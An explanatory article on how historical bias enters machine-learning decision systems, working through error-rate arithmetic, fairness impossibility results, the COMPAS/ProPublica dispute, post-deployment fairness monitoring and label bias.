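# Historical bias in automated decision systems, and monitoring for injustice after deployment

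## How decision systems learn from past records

An automated decision system is software that scores or classifies people to make decisions about them, or to help someone else do so. Judges consult these systems when setting bail, employers use them to sort job applications, and lenders use them to grant or refuse credit. Many are built with machine learning. Engineers give a program a large set of past cases, and the program finds which recorded facts tended to go with which outcomes, so the engineers do not write the rules by hand.

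Where police, employers or banks treated one group worse than another, their records contain the results, and a program that matches those records closely will tend to repeat the pattern. In their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) warn that such records "will almost always reflect historical prejudices against certain social groups". Monitoring for injustice after deployment means measuring whom a system's mistakes affect while it is in use, and acting on the results. Much of the debate about how to do this began with a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

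### From past cases to a decision

Suppose a county court wants to know which defendants are likely to offend again if released. Its clerks pull the files of 10,000 people the court released at least two years ago. From each file they copy facts the court knew at the time: age, current charge, number of earlier arrests, employment and postcode. These are the input features. The clerks then add a column for the label, the recorded outcome that the model must predict. The court cares about new crimes, but nobody has a full record of those. Police do record arrests, so the label is whether the person was rearrested within two years, which is what "reoffend" means in this example.

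How fair a decision system is depends a good deal on the choice of label. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) imagines an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If poorer staff live further out and depend on bad transport, that label counts against them however well they work.

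Next the engineers set some files aside for testing and fit a model to the rest. The simplest model to picture is a lookup table that lists, for each combination of features, the share of past defendants with that combination who reoffended. If 200 files belong to 22-year-olds with three earlier arrests, and 120 of those people reoffended, the entry is 0.60, and the next defendant with those features scores 0.60. *Classification*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes this table as the ideal score, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error. In most real cases the table is impossible to build, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features and most rows would be empty. So a learning algorithm fits a formula instead, such as a weighted sum of the features, and adjusts the weights until the predictions are as close as possible to the recorded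 outcomes. The engineers then test the formula on the files they set aside.

A score of 0.60 therefore describes people in the old files who resembled this defendant in the details that clerks happened to copy, not this defendant's own chances.

Someone has to choose the cut-off above which a defendant counts as high risk, and the right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If flagging someone who would not reoffend is as bad as missing someone who would, the best cut-off is a 50% probability of reoffending. If a miss is *c* times as bad as a needless flag, the best cut-off is 1/(1 + *c*). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates of this ratio for criminal justice that range from 2.6 to more than 15, which would put the cut-off anywhere from 28% down to about 6%. Past records cannot determine the right cut-off, because choosing it requires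 a judgement about harm to defendants and harm to possible victims.

The last step is the decision. Software may make it automatically, as a spam filter does, or a judge may make it after seeing the score. The difference is often smaller than it looks because, as Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, people tend to follow a computer's advice, sometimes for lack of time or skill to do otherwise and sometimes to reduce their own responsibility. Either way, the decision affects what happens to the defendant, and the result goes into the records that engineers will use to build the next model, creating a feedback loop.

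### Counting the errors

Two years after launch, the court checks the first 100 defendants the system scored. Forty have reoffended, including 30 of the 50 whom the system flagged as high risk.

| | Rated low risk | Flagged high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Reoffended | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged as high risk, which is 20 of 60, or 33%. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who were rated low risk, which is 10 of 40, or 25%. Of the 50 people flagged, 30 reoffended, so 60% of the flags were correct.

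Two of these figures count the same 20 people, who were flagged but did not reoffend. They make up a third of everyone who did not reoffend and 40% of everyone flagged. A defendant who knows she will not reoffend has reason to care about the first figure, while a judge looking at a flag wants the second. The word "positive" can also be confusing, because here it means the bad outcome, while in hiring it usually means getting the job.

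The rates are not free to move independently. Chouldechova gives the equation that ties them together:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here *p* is the share of people who reoffend, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are correct. With the court's numbers, the formula gives 40/60 × 20/30 × 30/40 = 1/3, which matches the table. The first and last terms multiply to give the number of correct flags per person who did not reoffend (30/60). The middle term is the number of wrong flags per correct flag (20/30). Any three of the four quantities determine the fourth.

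To ask whether the system treats two groups alike, the court would draw up one such table for each group and compare them. Five terms cover most of what people compare:

- The base rate is the share of a group that has the recorded outcome, 40% in the example.
- A score has calibration if a given score corresponds to the same outcome rate in each group.
- A system has predictive parity if people flagged as high risk have the outcome equally often in each group.
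- Error rates are equal if the false positive rate is the same in each group and the false negative rate is too.
- Selection rates are equal if the same share of each group receives the favourable decision, which in this court is the low-risk rating.

Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a particular cut-off. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of people who score 0.6 reoffend, as do 90% of those who score 0.9. If nearly all the flagged members of one group score 0.6 and nearly all those of the other score 0.9, a flag is right far more often in the second group, even though the score is calibrated in both.

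### What historical bias is

Historical bias is past unequal treatment reflected in training data, even when the data are accurate. It is hard to spot because checking the data against the original records would reveal no errors. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that had far more applicants than places in the 1980s and built a program to sort them, using its admission files from earlier years as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the files accurately recorded the decisions of biased selectors.

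Historical bias is easy to confuse with sampling error, which comes from having too few cases. If the true false positive rate is one in three, the rate measured in a group with 10 people who did not reoffend will typically be off by about 15 percentage points by chance, compared with about 1.5 points in a group with 1,000. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard fairness measures often flag violations that are essentially noise in small overlapping groups, such as older women of one ethnicity. Lopsided data can cause a related problem, because a model may have too few examples of a group to predict well for it.

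More data helps with both of those, but not with historical bias. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) shows why with two examples. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, so she collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, trained on human ratings of earlier candidates, and it rates women poorly. He also collects more data on women, but the model does not improve. Suresh and Guttag trace his failure to the label, because the model learned from people's ratings of candidates instead of their actual qualifications. If the raters marked women down, the added files contain the same bias.

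A perfect label would not remove historical bias. Even a flawless record of crime would reflect whatever history led to more of it in poor neighbourhoods. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched reality. Statistics alone cannot decide whether it should have. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes this judgement part of its definition: historical bias exists where a variable that matters to the task depends on a sensitive trait and in principle should not. Someone who regards the existing differences between groups as legitimate will find no historical bias in the same data. A claim of historical bias is therefore partly a moral claim, and anyone who monitors for it needs to be able to defend it as one.

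Deliberate discrimination is also different from historical bias. An employer can use software to keep a group out on purpose, perhaps by choosing a requirement he knows its members seldom meet. With historical bias, the system reproduces the old pattern even though the engineers may mean well and the judge may never look at a defendant's race.

### Why removing race or sex does not remove it

Deleting the race column from the data does not ensure that a model won't discriminate by race, because other columns carry much of the same information. In a segregated city, postcode is a strong clue to race, and where police have stopped one group more often, so is the number of earlier arrests. Individual clues can also be very weak. *Classification* mentions that visits to Pinterest were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One such clue is useless for guessing a person's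 sex, but a browsing history contains many, and together they allow a good guess. If a model relied on the deleted column, retraining without it tends to produce an essentially equivalent model from the remaining columns.

Stanford MSE 125's course chapter *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* compares two models that predict loan repayment for 5,000 simulated people. The first model used each person's group and a direct measure of their ability to repay, and it predicted repayment 10.5 percentage points more often for one group than for the other. The second used only a stand-in for postcode, which depended partly on group and partly on ability to repay. Its predictions still differed by group, with a gap of 14.7 points, even though it had no group column. The gap probably grew because the second model also lacked the direct measure of ability to repay.

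Deleting the stand-ins as well rarely solves the problem. Earlier arrests may help predict later ones, but they also reflect where police patrol, and dropping the column removes both kinds of information.

US law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that puts a group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. In a 1971 case summarised in Nolo's *disparate impact discrimination*, the Supreme Court ruled that employers cannot use neutral tests that "freeze" the effects of earlier discrimination.

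### Audits and monitoring

An audit examines a system at one point in time. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) calls its result "a dated claim". Facchini asked commercial language models to decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. Only one model was still available under the same name a year later. Its pattern of bias had changed significantly, though it still favoured founders from elite universities.

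Continuous monitoring is repeated measurement of a system in use, with rules for what happens when a result crosses a limit. It is meant to detect fairness drift, a change over time in the gap between groups, and its tools differ from an auditor's. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that two open-source toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, evaluate a model at a single moment. It describes a monitor that adds up small excesses from one period to the next, so a gap too small to trigger an alarm in any one month can still trigger one over a year.

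In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examines five years of records from a public job agency in Barcelona and argues that an organisation that uses a system has a standing duty to monitor it. Monitoring can catch a disparity as it emerges, and it leaves a running record for later auditors. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's chances of reaching a shortlist shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining of the software. Shortlisting rates roughly halved for everyone over the same years, so the agency may not have become any fairer. Still, an audit from either year would have been a poor guide to the other. Galdón-Clavell, who works for an auditing firm, wants monitoring to supplement independent audits, not replace them.

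Much of the monitoring done after deployment is unrelated to justice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, groups monitoring under six headline questions, none of them about which groups bear the errors. The questions include whether a system still works as intended, whether it is secure and whether it complies with regulations.

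The omission matters even in the invented court. Suppose its 100 defendants form two groups of 50, each with 20 people who reoffend and 30 who do not. At first, each group receives ten of the 20 wrong flags, so both have a false positive rate of 33%. A year later, among another 100 defendants with the same make-up, the first group receives 16 wrong flags and the second receives four, and nothing else has changed. The first group's false positive rate has risen to 53%, and the second's has fallen to 13%. The system is still right about 70 people in 100, and its overall false positive rate is still one in three, so a monitor that tracked only those overall figures would raise no alarm.

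Justice-focused monitoring examines each group separately in this way, and it must also lead to correction and redress. Someone must have the power to change the cut-off, retrain the model or withdraw it, and someone must go back to the 16 people who were wrongly flagged and reopen any court decisions about them.

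## The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk score that Northpointe, an American company, sells to courts, jails and probation offices. In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants, which Northpointe denied. Both sides used the same records and got largely consistent figures, but they disagreed about which errors matter. Researchers soon proved that no imperfect score could meet both sides' standards of fairness while police rearrested one group more often than the other.

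### How Broward County used the score

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that began the dispute, reports that COMPAS draws on 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and the other answers come from criminal records. One question asks whether a parent ever went to jail or prison, and another asks how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. None of the questions asks about race, but Tim Brennan, the statistician who co-founded Northpointe, told the reporters that it is hard to leave out everything that correlates with race, such as poverty and joblessness, without losing accuracy.

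The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10 for several risks, including the risk of any new offence and the risk of a violent one. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016 it told ProPublica that education and employment were among the factors in its formula, but it kept the calculation secret.

The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, began using COMPAS in 2008. Its jails were crowded, and it wanted to identify defendants it could safely release before trial instead of building another jail. Staff scored nearly everyone soon after booking and gave the scores to the judges who decided on release. The county paid about $22,000 a year for the system. It did not use the scores in sentencing, and the judge who oversaw most of the release hearings told ProPublica that he had not relied on them for a couple of years.

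Wisconsin judges saw the scores at sentencing. In 2013, one of them threw out a plea deal for a man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail. The judge said the man's risk assessment was about as bad as it could be and sent him to state prison for two years. On appeal, Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have chosen that length without seeing the score.

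Probation departments in New York State, outside New York City, were also using COMPAS by 2010. Some of these places may have stopped since, but *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2025) still describes it as widely used in the United States.

Other researchers had checked COMPAS before ProPublica did. A team at Florida State University found in 2010 that it predicted about equally well for each race in Broward, but they did not compare how often it wrongly flagged people in each group. A 2012 study of more than 16,000 New York probationers did not look at race.

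### ProPublica's study

ProPublica used Florida's strong open-records laws to obtain the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. It published its method separately in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016). The reporters kept the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court records up to 1 April 2016. They checked 400 cases at random and found errors in 3.75%. Their main error tables cover 7,214 people, whom they believed they could follow for two years.

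A person counted as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, the period used in Northpointe's guide for practitioners. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count. The reporters treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They chose that cut-off because the guide said supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

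| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants had a score of 5 or more. Among those who did reoffend, the opposite mistake was more common for white defendants, nearly half of whom had a low score.

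A higher cut-off lowered both false positive rates but widened the ratio between them. When Larson and colleagues counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The separate score for violent crime had a similar gap, at 38% against 18%, and was much less reliable. Only 20% of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent crime.

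Because Black defendants in the sample had higher recidivism rates, the reporters also used a regression to estimate how race related to the score when age, sex, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending were held fixed. They found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than otherwise similar white defendants to score 5 or more. The 45% figure applies to the regression's baseline case, a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no earlier offences and does not reoffend. For someone already very likely to get a high score, the same result implies a much smaller percentage difference.

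Chouldechova ran a similar check on people who did not reoffend. Before any adjustment, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the type of charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. The gap also persisted among people with short records who were charged only with a misdemeanour. Differences in criminal history therefore explain part of the gap in false positives, but not all of it.

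### The replies

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. In a short public version, *Response to ProPublica*, the company accused the reporters of using statistics that ignore the two groups' different base rates. It wanted to take people with the same rating and measure how many reoffended.

ProPublica's own counts look quite different when grouped by score. Among people with a score of 5 or more, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend. Among people with a lower score, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended. Black defendants' high scores were therefore wrong slightly less often than white defendants', and their low scores slightly more often. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if COMPAS had simply exaggerated the danger from Black defendants.

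A second reply came in September 2016 from three criminal justice researchers who said they were not advocating for COMPAS. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, worried that the article would turn policymakers against risk scores in general, at a time when such scores might help to reduce imprisonment. They made five criticisms:

- ProPublica tested the score on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had developed it for people on probation or parole.
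- It forced a three-level rating into a yes-or-no prediction.
- It mistook a difference in average scores for bias.
- It ignored the established standards for detecting bias in educational and psychological tests.
- It overstated weak results.

The last point is fair. ProPublica based its claim that the score worked differently by race partly on a result with a *p*-value of 0.0578. If there were no real difference, chance would still produce one at least that large nearly 6% of the time. The result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, and a strong effect should have produced a much smaller *p*-value in a sample of more than 10,000 people.

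The complaint about people awaiting trial is weaker as a defence of the system. Broward County used the score on those people, so its errors affected them. If COMPAS was unsuitable for them, that is reason to question the county's choice to use it as well as ProPublica's study. Anyone who monitors a decision system has to test it on the people it is used on, even if the manufacturer designed it for others.

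Flores and colleagues then tested calibration, which they considered the correct test. They predicted new arrests from the COMPAS score, age and sex, and found that adding race did not significantly improve the prediction. The score also ranked people about equally well in both groups. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% among white defendants. Reoffending rates within each rating were close too. Among those with high scores, 75% of Black defendants and 73% of white defendants reoffended, compared with 56% and 53% for medium scores. The gap was larger for low scores, at 35% and 29%.

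The disparity ProPublica had reported remained in their reanalysis. In a slightly smaller sample, they found false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants with the low cut-off, and 14% and 5% with the high one. They argued that such rates are a poor test of bias, but did not show that the rates were wrong.

ProPublica answered Northpointe's criticisms point by point. It conceded one small error, which affected four of 10,985 records, and stood by the rest of its analysis. It noted that the disparity was larger at the higher cut-off Northpointe preferred, and that it had already accounted for different reoffending rates in its regression. It also claimed that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores.

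ProPublica's own table contradicts that last claim, since 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants. The mistake came from misreading a likelihood ratio, which compares how often reoffenders and non-reoffenders receive a flag. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, so a flag was stronger evidence of reoffending for white defendants. But the chance that a flagged defendant will reoffend also depends on the group's overall reoffending rate. A flag raised that chance from 39% to 59% for white defendants and from 51% to 63% for Black defendants.

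### Why both sets of figures can be right

Chouldechova's equation linking the error rates, which she published during the dispute, explains how COMPAS could pass one side's test and fail the other's. With FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, *p* for the base rate and PPV for the share of flags that are correct, it is:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's figures fit the formula for both groups:

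- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.45
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.23

A hypothetical version of COMPAS could treat the groups alike in the ways Northpointe emphasised and also miss the same share of reoffenders in each. If both groups had the whole-sample figures, a PPV of 0.61 and a false negative rate of 0.374, they would differ only in *p*. The false positive rates would then be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, so the gap would shrink only from 21 percentage points to about 16.

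A group with a higher reoffending rate receives more flags for its size. If 39% of flags are wrong in each group, that group also receives more wrong flags for its size. It has proportionally fewer non-reoffenders, so a larger share of them is wrongly flagged. Any score of similar accuracy would therefore produce most of the gap that ProPublica found, if its flags were equally reliable for both groups and it missed the same share of reoffenders in each.

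Equalizing false positive rates requires giving up something else. Chouldechova considered lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate while keeping flags equally reliable. The score would then miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the reliability of flags differ. If both groups had the false positive and false negative rates of the whole sample, 32% and 37%, then 67% of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 56% of flagged white defendants. Because the same flag would mean a different likelihood of reoffending for each group, a judge would have a reason to take race into account when reading it.

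A related theorem covers scores that have no cut-off at all. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions for a score that states a probability:

- The score is calibrated within each group, so that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 reoffend.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
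- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. A short calculation shows why. Let *a* be the average score of reoffenders and *b* the average score of non-reoffenders, with each the same in both groups. In a calibrated score, a group's average score equals its base rate, so *p* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Rearranged, this is

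*p*/(1 − *p*) = *b*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so *p* must be the same too. The only exception is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, when the right-hand side is zero divided by zero. In that case every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three, but a badly built score can still fail. The theorem applies to scores from any source, including a judge's mental estimate of each defendant's risk.

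These proofs make unequal error rates weaker evidence that a score was badly built, but the errors can still do harm. Chouldechova showed that if every flag adds the same penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend equals the penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag meant 100 more days in jail, Black defendants who were not going to reoffend would spend an average of 21 more days there than white defendants who were not going to reoffend. This would be true even if each score corresponded to the same probability of reoffending in both groups.

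### An error in the follow-up period

Three years later, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) showed that ProPublica had made a mistake that both sides had missed. ProPublica's court records ended on 1 April 2016, so to follow everyone for two years, it should have left out anyone whom the county scored after 1 April 2014. It left out people scored after that date who had not reoffended, but kept 998 who had.

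Removing those people lowers the share who reoffended within two years from 45.1% to 36.2%, but ProPublica's main finding still holds. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and all 998 did. The false negative rates barely change, because the removed reoffenders had much the same mix of low and higher scores as those who remained.

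The figures that Northpointe relied on change more. In the corrected data, only about half of flagged defendants reoffended (55% of Black defendants and 49% of white defendants, down from 63% and 59%), and the difference between the groups grew from four percentage points to six. The base rates fell to 43% and 30%, but they still differ widely, so the mathematical conflict remains. If both groups are given the same PPV and false negative rate, as in the earlier exercise, the corrected figures produce false positive rates of about 43% and 25%.

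Barenstein thought the mistake might have limited practical importance, and doubted that Northpointe had made a similar one when it built the score. Even so, many researchers had used the file as it was to test new definitions of fairness. The same mistake is easy to make with any system in use. A new arrest enters the records at once, but nobody can confirm that a person has gone two years without one until the two years are over. Someone who counts outcomes as they arrive will therefore overestimate the failure rate among the most recent cases.

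### Age and secrecy

Because Northpointe kept its formula secret, outsiders had to guess how COMPAS used each fact. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) focused on age. Northpointe's guide gave an equation for the violence score in which risk falls by the same amount with each year of age, but the Florida data suggested that the relationship was curved. When challenged, the company said the equation was only an informal description and that technical details were beyond the guide's scope.

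If the true score drops steeply through a person's early twenties, a regression that adjusts for age with a straight line, as Chouldechova's did, or with three broad age bands, as ProPublica's did, will miss part of the effect of being young. If the Black defendants in the sample tend to be younger, the regression may attribute that missing part to race. This could explain some of the gap that remained after adjustment. It cannot explain the difference between 44.9% and 23.5%, because those rates come from simple counts with no adjustment for age.

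Rudin and colleagues also question whether courts need a secret formula. They report that very simple rules predict reoffending about as well as complicated models. One such rule predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. They do not recommend using this rule, but its weaknesses are easy to see and criticise. They suspect that much of the COMPAS questionnaire is unnecessary, because the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 items.

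Defendants do not have full access to the workings of COMPAS, though Northpointe said that the agencies using it do. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), a man whose sentencing judge had cited his COMPAS result argued that use of the score violated his right to due process. The state's Supreme Court rejected his claim, stressing that the score was only advisory, but required reports containing a score to warn judges that the company had kept the weights secret. Rudin and colleagues doubt that this warning solves much. A judge who does not know how heavily the score already counts a defendant's youth can't sensibly adjust for it, and a defendant cannot easily discover that a typing error has raised his score. By 2020 Northpointe was trying to publish its model under patent.

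The secrecy of the COMPAS formula hindered defendants and researchers, but ProPublica could still measure the tool's errors because it needed only each defendant's score, outcome and race. A county could have done the same once it had used COMPAS for two years.

### Does COMPAS make the bias worse?

ProPublica's study could not determine whether COMPAS had passed on a disparity or enlarged it. Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, and Khern-am-nuai, who teaches information systems at McGill University, argue that COMPAS enlarges it. They use causal inference, a set of methods for estimating what would change if one factor were different and the rest stayed the same. They conclude that race causes higher COMPAS scores and is not merely correlated with them, and that models of this type amplify the bias in their training data.

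The claim about amplification depends on knowing what data COMPAS was developed on. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call ProPublica's file the COMPAS training dataset, but Barenstein notes that Northpointe has never made its development data public. The dates don't fit either, because the file contains people scored in 2013 and 2014, and Broward County had been using COMPAS since 2008. A new model trained on this file might well exaggerate the pattern in it, which would be a useful warning about similar models. But it would not establish how much bias COMPAS added to Northpointe's own data, which could have been more or less biased than the Broward records.

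COMPAS has no question about race, so if race causes higher scores, it must do so through something else, such as earlier arrests, unemployment or the imprisonment of a parent. Estimating any effect that remains after accounting for such differences requires data on them. ProPublica's file includes age, sex, charges and earlier offences. Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the general score but lacked the data for two of its parts, one covering work and education and the other substance abuse.

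Suppose two defendants have the same age and record, but the Black defendant is out of work and gets a higher score for that reason. An analyst without employment data would attribute the difference to race, while one with that data would attribute it to a question about jobs. Either result might reveal an injustice, particularly if he lost his job because of discrimination. But the remedies differ, since a county can drop a question about jobs far more easily than find an unknown fault in a secret formula. The causal finding is therefore best read as evidence that race and the score remain connected after adjusting for the recorded facts. It is much weaker evidence about which part of COMPAS is responsible.

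Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also dispute that a fairer score must be less accurate. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, used the Broward data to argue that the trade-off can be large in practice. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that such work measures accuracy against new arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model can become less accurate at predicting arrests without getting worse at predicting crime.

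That is a sound objection to treating the measured cost as the true one, but it is harder to prove that the true cost is zero. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves say that there are reliable figures only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. They suggest that a fairer model could even predict violent crime better, but testing this would probably require counting arrests for violence, which also depend on police decisions.

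### What the dispute left unproved

ProPublica measured errors in COMPAS's output. It did not trace them to discrimination in the data Northpointe used to build the score, and could not have done so without that data and the formula. Unequal error rates are consistent with historical bias, but the arithmetic shows that a fairly ordinary score would also be expected to produce them when applied to two groups with different rearrest rates. The Broward data cannot establish why those rates differed.

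Both sides also used rearrest to measure who had reoffended, although that measure may be biased. This weakens Northpointe's defence as much as ProPublica's attack. If police were quicker to arrest Black defendants, some of the "correct" flags that made COMPAS look even-handed would reflect how police behaved, not how defendants did. Flores and colleagues acknowledged that rearrest rates describe the criminal justice system as well as defendants, but they still treated the match between scores and arrests as evidence against bias.

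It is also unclear how much harm the scores did in Broward County. Angwin and colleagues found only a slight correlation between higher scores and longer jail stays before trial, and they noted that people with high scores may also be poorer and less able to pay for release. There is some evidence that judges responded to the scores. Barenstein cites a 2018 working paper by Cowgill, based on ProPublica's data, which found a non-trivial effect where one risk label changes to the next. Defendants just above and just below such a point are nearly alike, so poverty or criminal record can't easily explain a jump there.

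The dispute also did not establish whether Black defendants would have fared better without COMPAS. Flores and colleagues thought that risk scores could reduce the bias already present in the courts. Rudin and colleagues objected to secrecy, but they too preferred an open score to a judge deciding without data. Testing this in Broward would have required comparing decisions made using the scores with those its judges made before 2008, or with those they made without seeing the scores. ProPublica's data begin in 2013, when the county was already scoring nearly everyone it booked.

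## Finding where past discrimination entered the data

ProPublica could not trace COMPAS's errors to their source, but an organisation that holds the training data, or can demand it from a supplier, can search for the source of its own system's errors. Past discrimination can enter the data through labels that record someone's decision or stand in for an outcome nobody measured. Other routes are outcomes that an earlier decision left unknown, too few records for some groups, and inputs that reveal group membership.

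Much of the search can be done without statistics. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) sets out 11 questions and applies them to four models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Published documents were enough to identify concerns. The models predict hospital use, which depends partly on insurance and access to care as well as on illness, and no validation study had compared their performance for Black and white patients.

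### Labels that record a past decision

The label column is the best place to start, first by finding out who filled it in. Labels such as "hired", "promoted" and "rated suitable" depend on a manager's opinion. If another manager could have labeled the same person differently, the label also reflects the manager's judgment. The British medical school's admissions program was based on labels of this kind.

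Amazon built a tool to review job applicants' résumés and later abandoned it. The tool had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", according to a 2018 report by Dastin cited in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026). Later accounts differ on the cause. Wang and colleagues treat it as a case of unrepresentative data, because most applicants in the training period were men. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) attributes this to records of past hiring in which men dominated some technical roles.

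The two explanations call for different fixes, because adding more résumés from women would correct a shortage but not biased decisions. In a model trained on both successful and rejected applicants, a shortage of women makes the estimate for the word "women's" unreliable but does not systematically lower it. A consistent penalty would suggest that recruiters had rejected applicants with the word on their résumés more often than comparable men.

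An employer can check its own labels by removing names and other signs of sex from a sample of old applications and asking new assessors to rate them. If women's applications do better than they did the first time and men's do not, the original assessors probably marked women down.

### Labels that stand in for something else

Some labels mislead even though they don't record anyone's opinion. Suppose a county releases 1,000 people from jail into each of two districts, Riverside and Hillside, and 20% of them reoffend in both. Police patrol Riverside heavily and detect half the offences there, but only a quarter of those in Hillside. If each reoffender commits one offence and every detected offence leads to an arrest, there will be 100 rearrests in Riverside (10%) and 50 in Hillside (5%). A model that estimates the chance of arrest perfectly will give people in Riverside twice the risk score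 of people in Hillside, although the two groups are equally likely to reoffend.

This is label bias, an error in which the label measures the outcome of interest differently for different groups. A calibration check against arrests will not find it, because the check uses the same flawed records as the training. Of the people who scored 10%, 10% were rearrested, and of those who scored 5%, 5% were, so the score passes. Neither more data nor a better algorithm would help, because the model already predicts arrest as well as anyone could. If most people in Riverside are Black and most in Hillside are white, the test Flores and colleagues ran on COMPAS would miss the county's racial disparity.

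Comparing error rates would at least reveal a gap. With a cut-off of 8%, the county would flag everyone in Riverside and nobody in Hillside. But it would see the same gap if people in Riverside really reoffended twice as often.

To tell these situations apart, the county needs a measure of offending that does not depend on the police. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites two studies that had one. In Seattle, researchers used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that police concentrated their resources in certain places, which led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Another team estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods, even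 after adjusting for how much people sped.

For any label of this kind, it helps to list the steps between the event that matters and its entry in the records. For an offence to be recorded, someone must see or report it. For an illness to be recorded, the sick person must get to a clinic and a doctor must order the test. If any step happens less readily for one group, the label is suspect.

### Health costs and health needs

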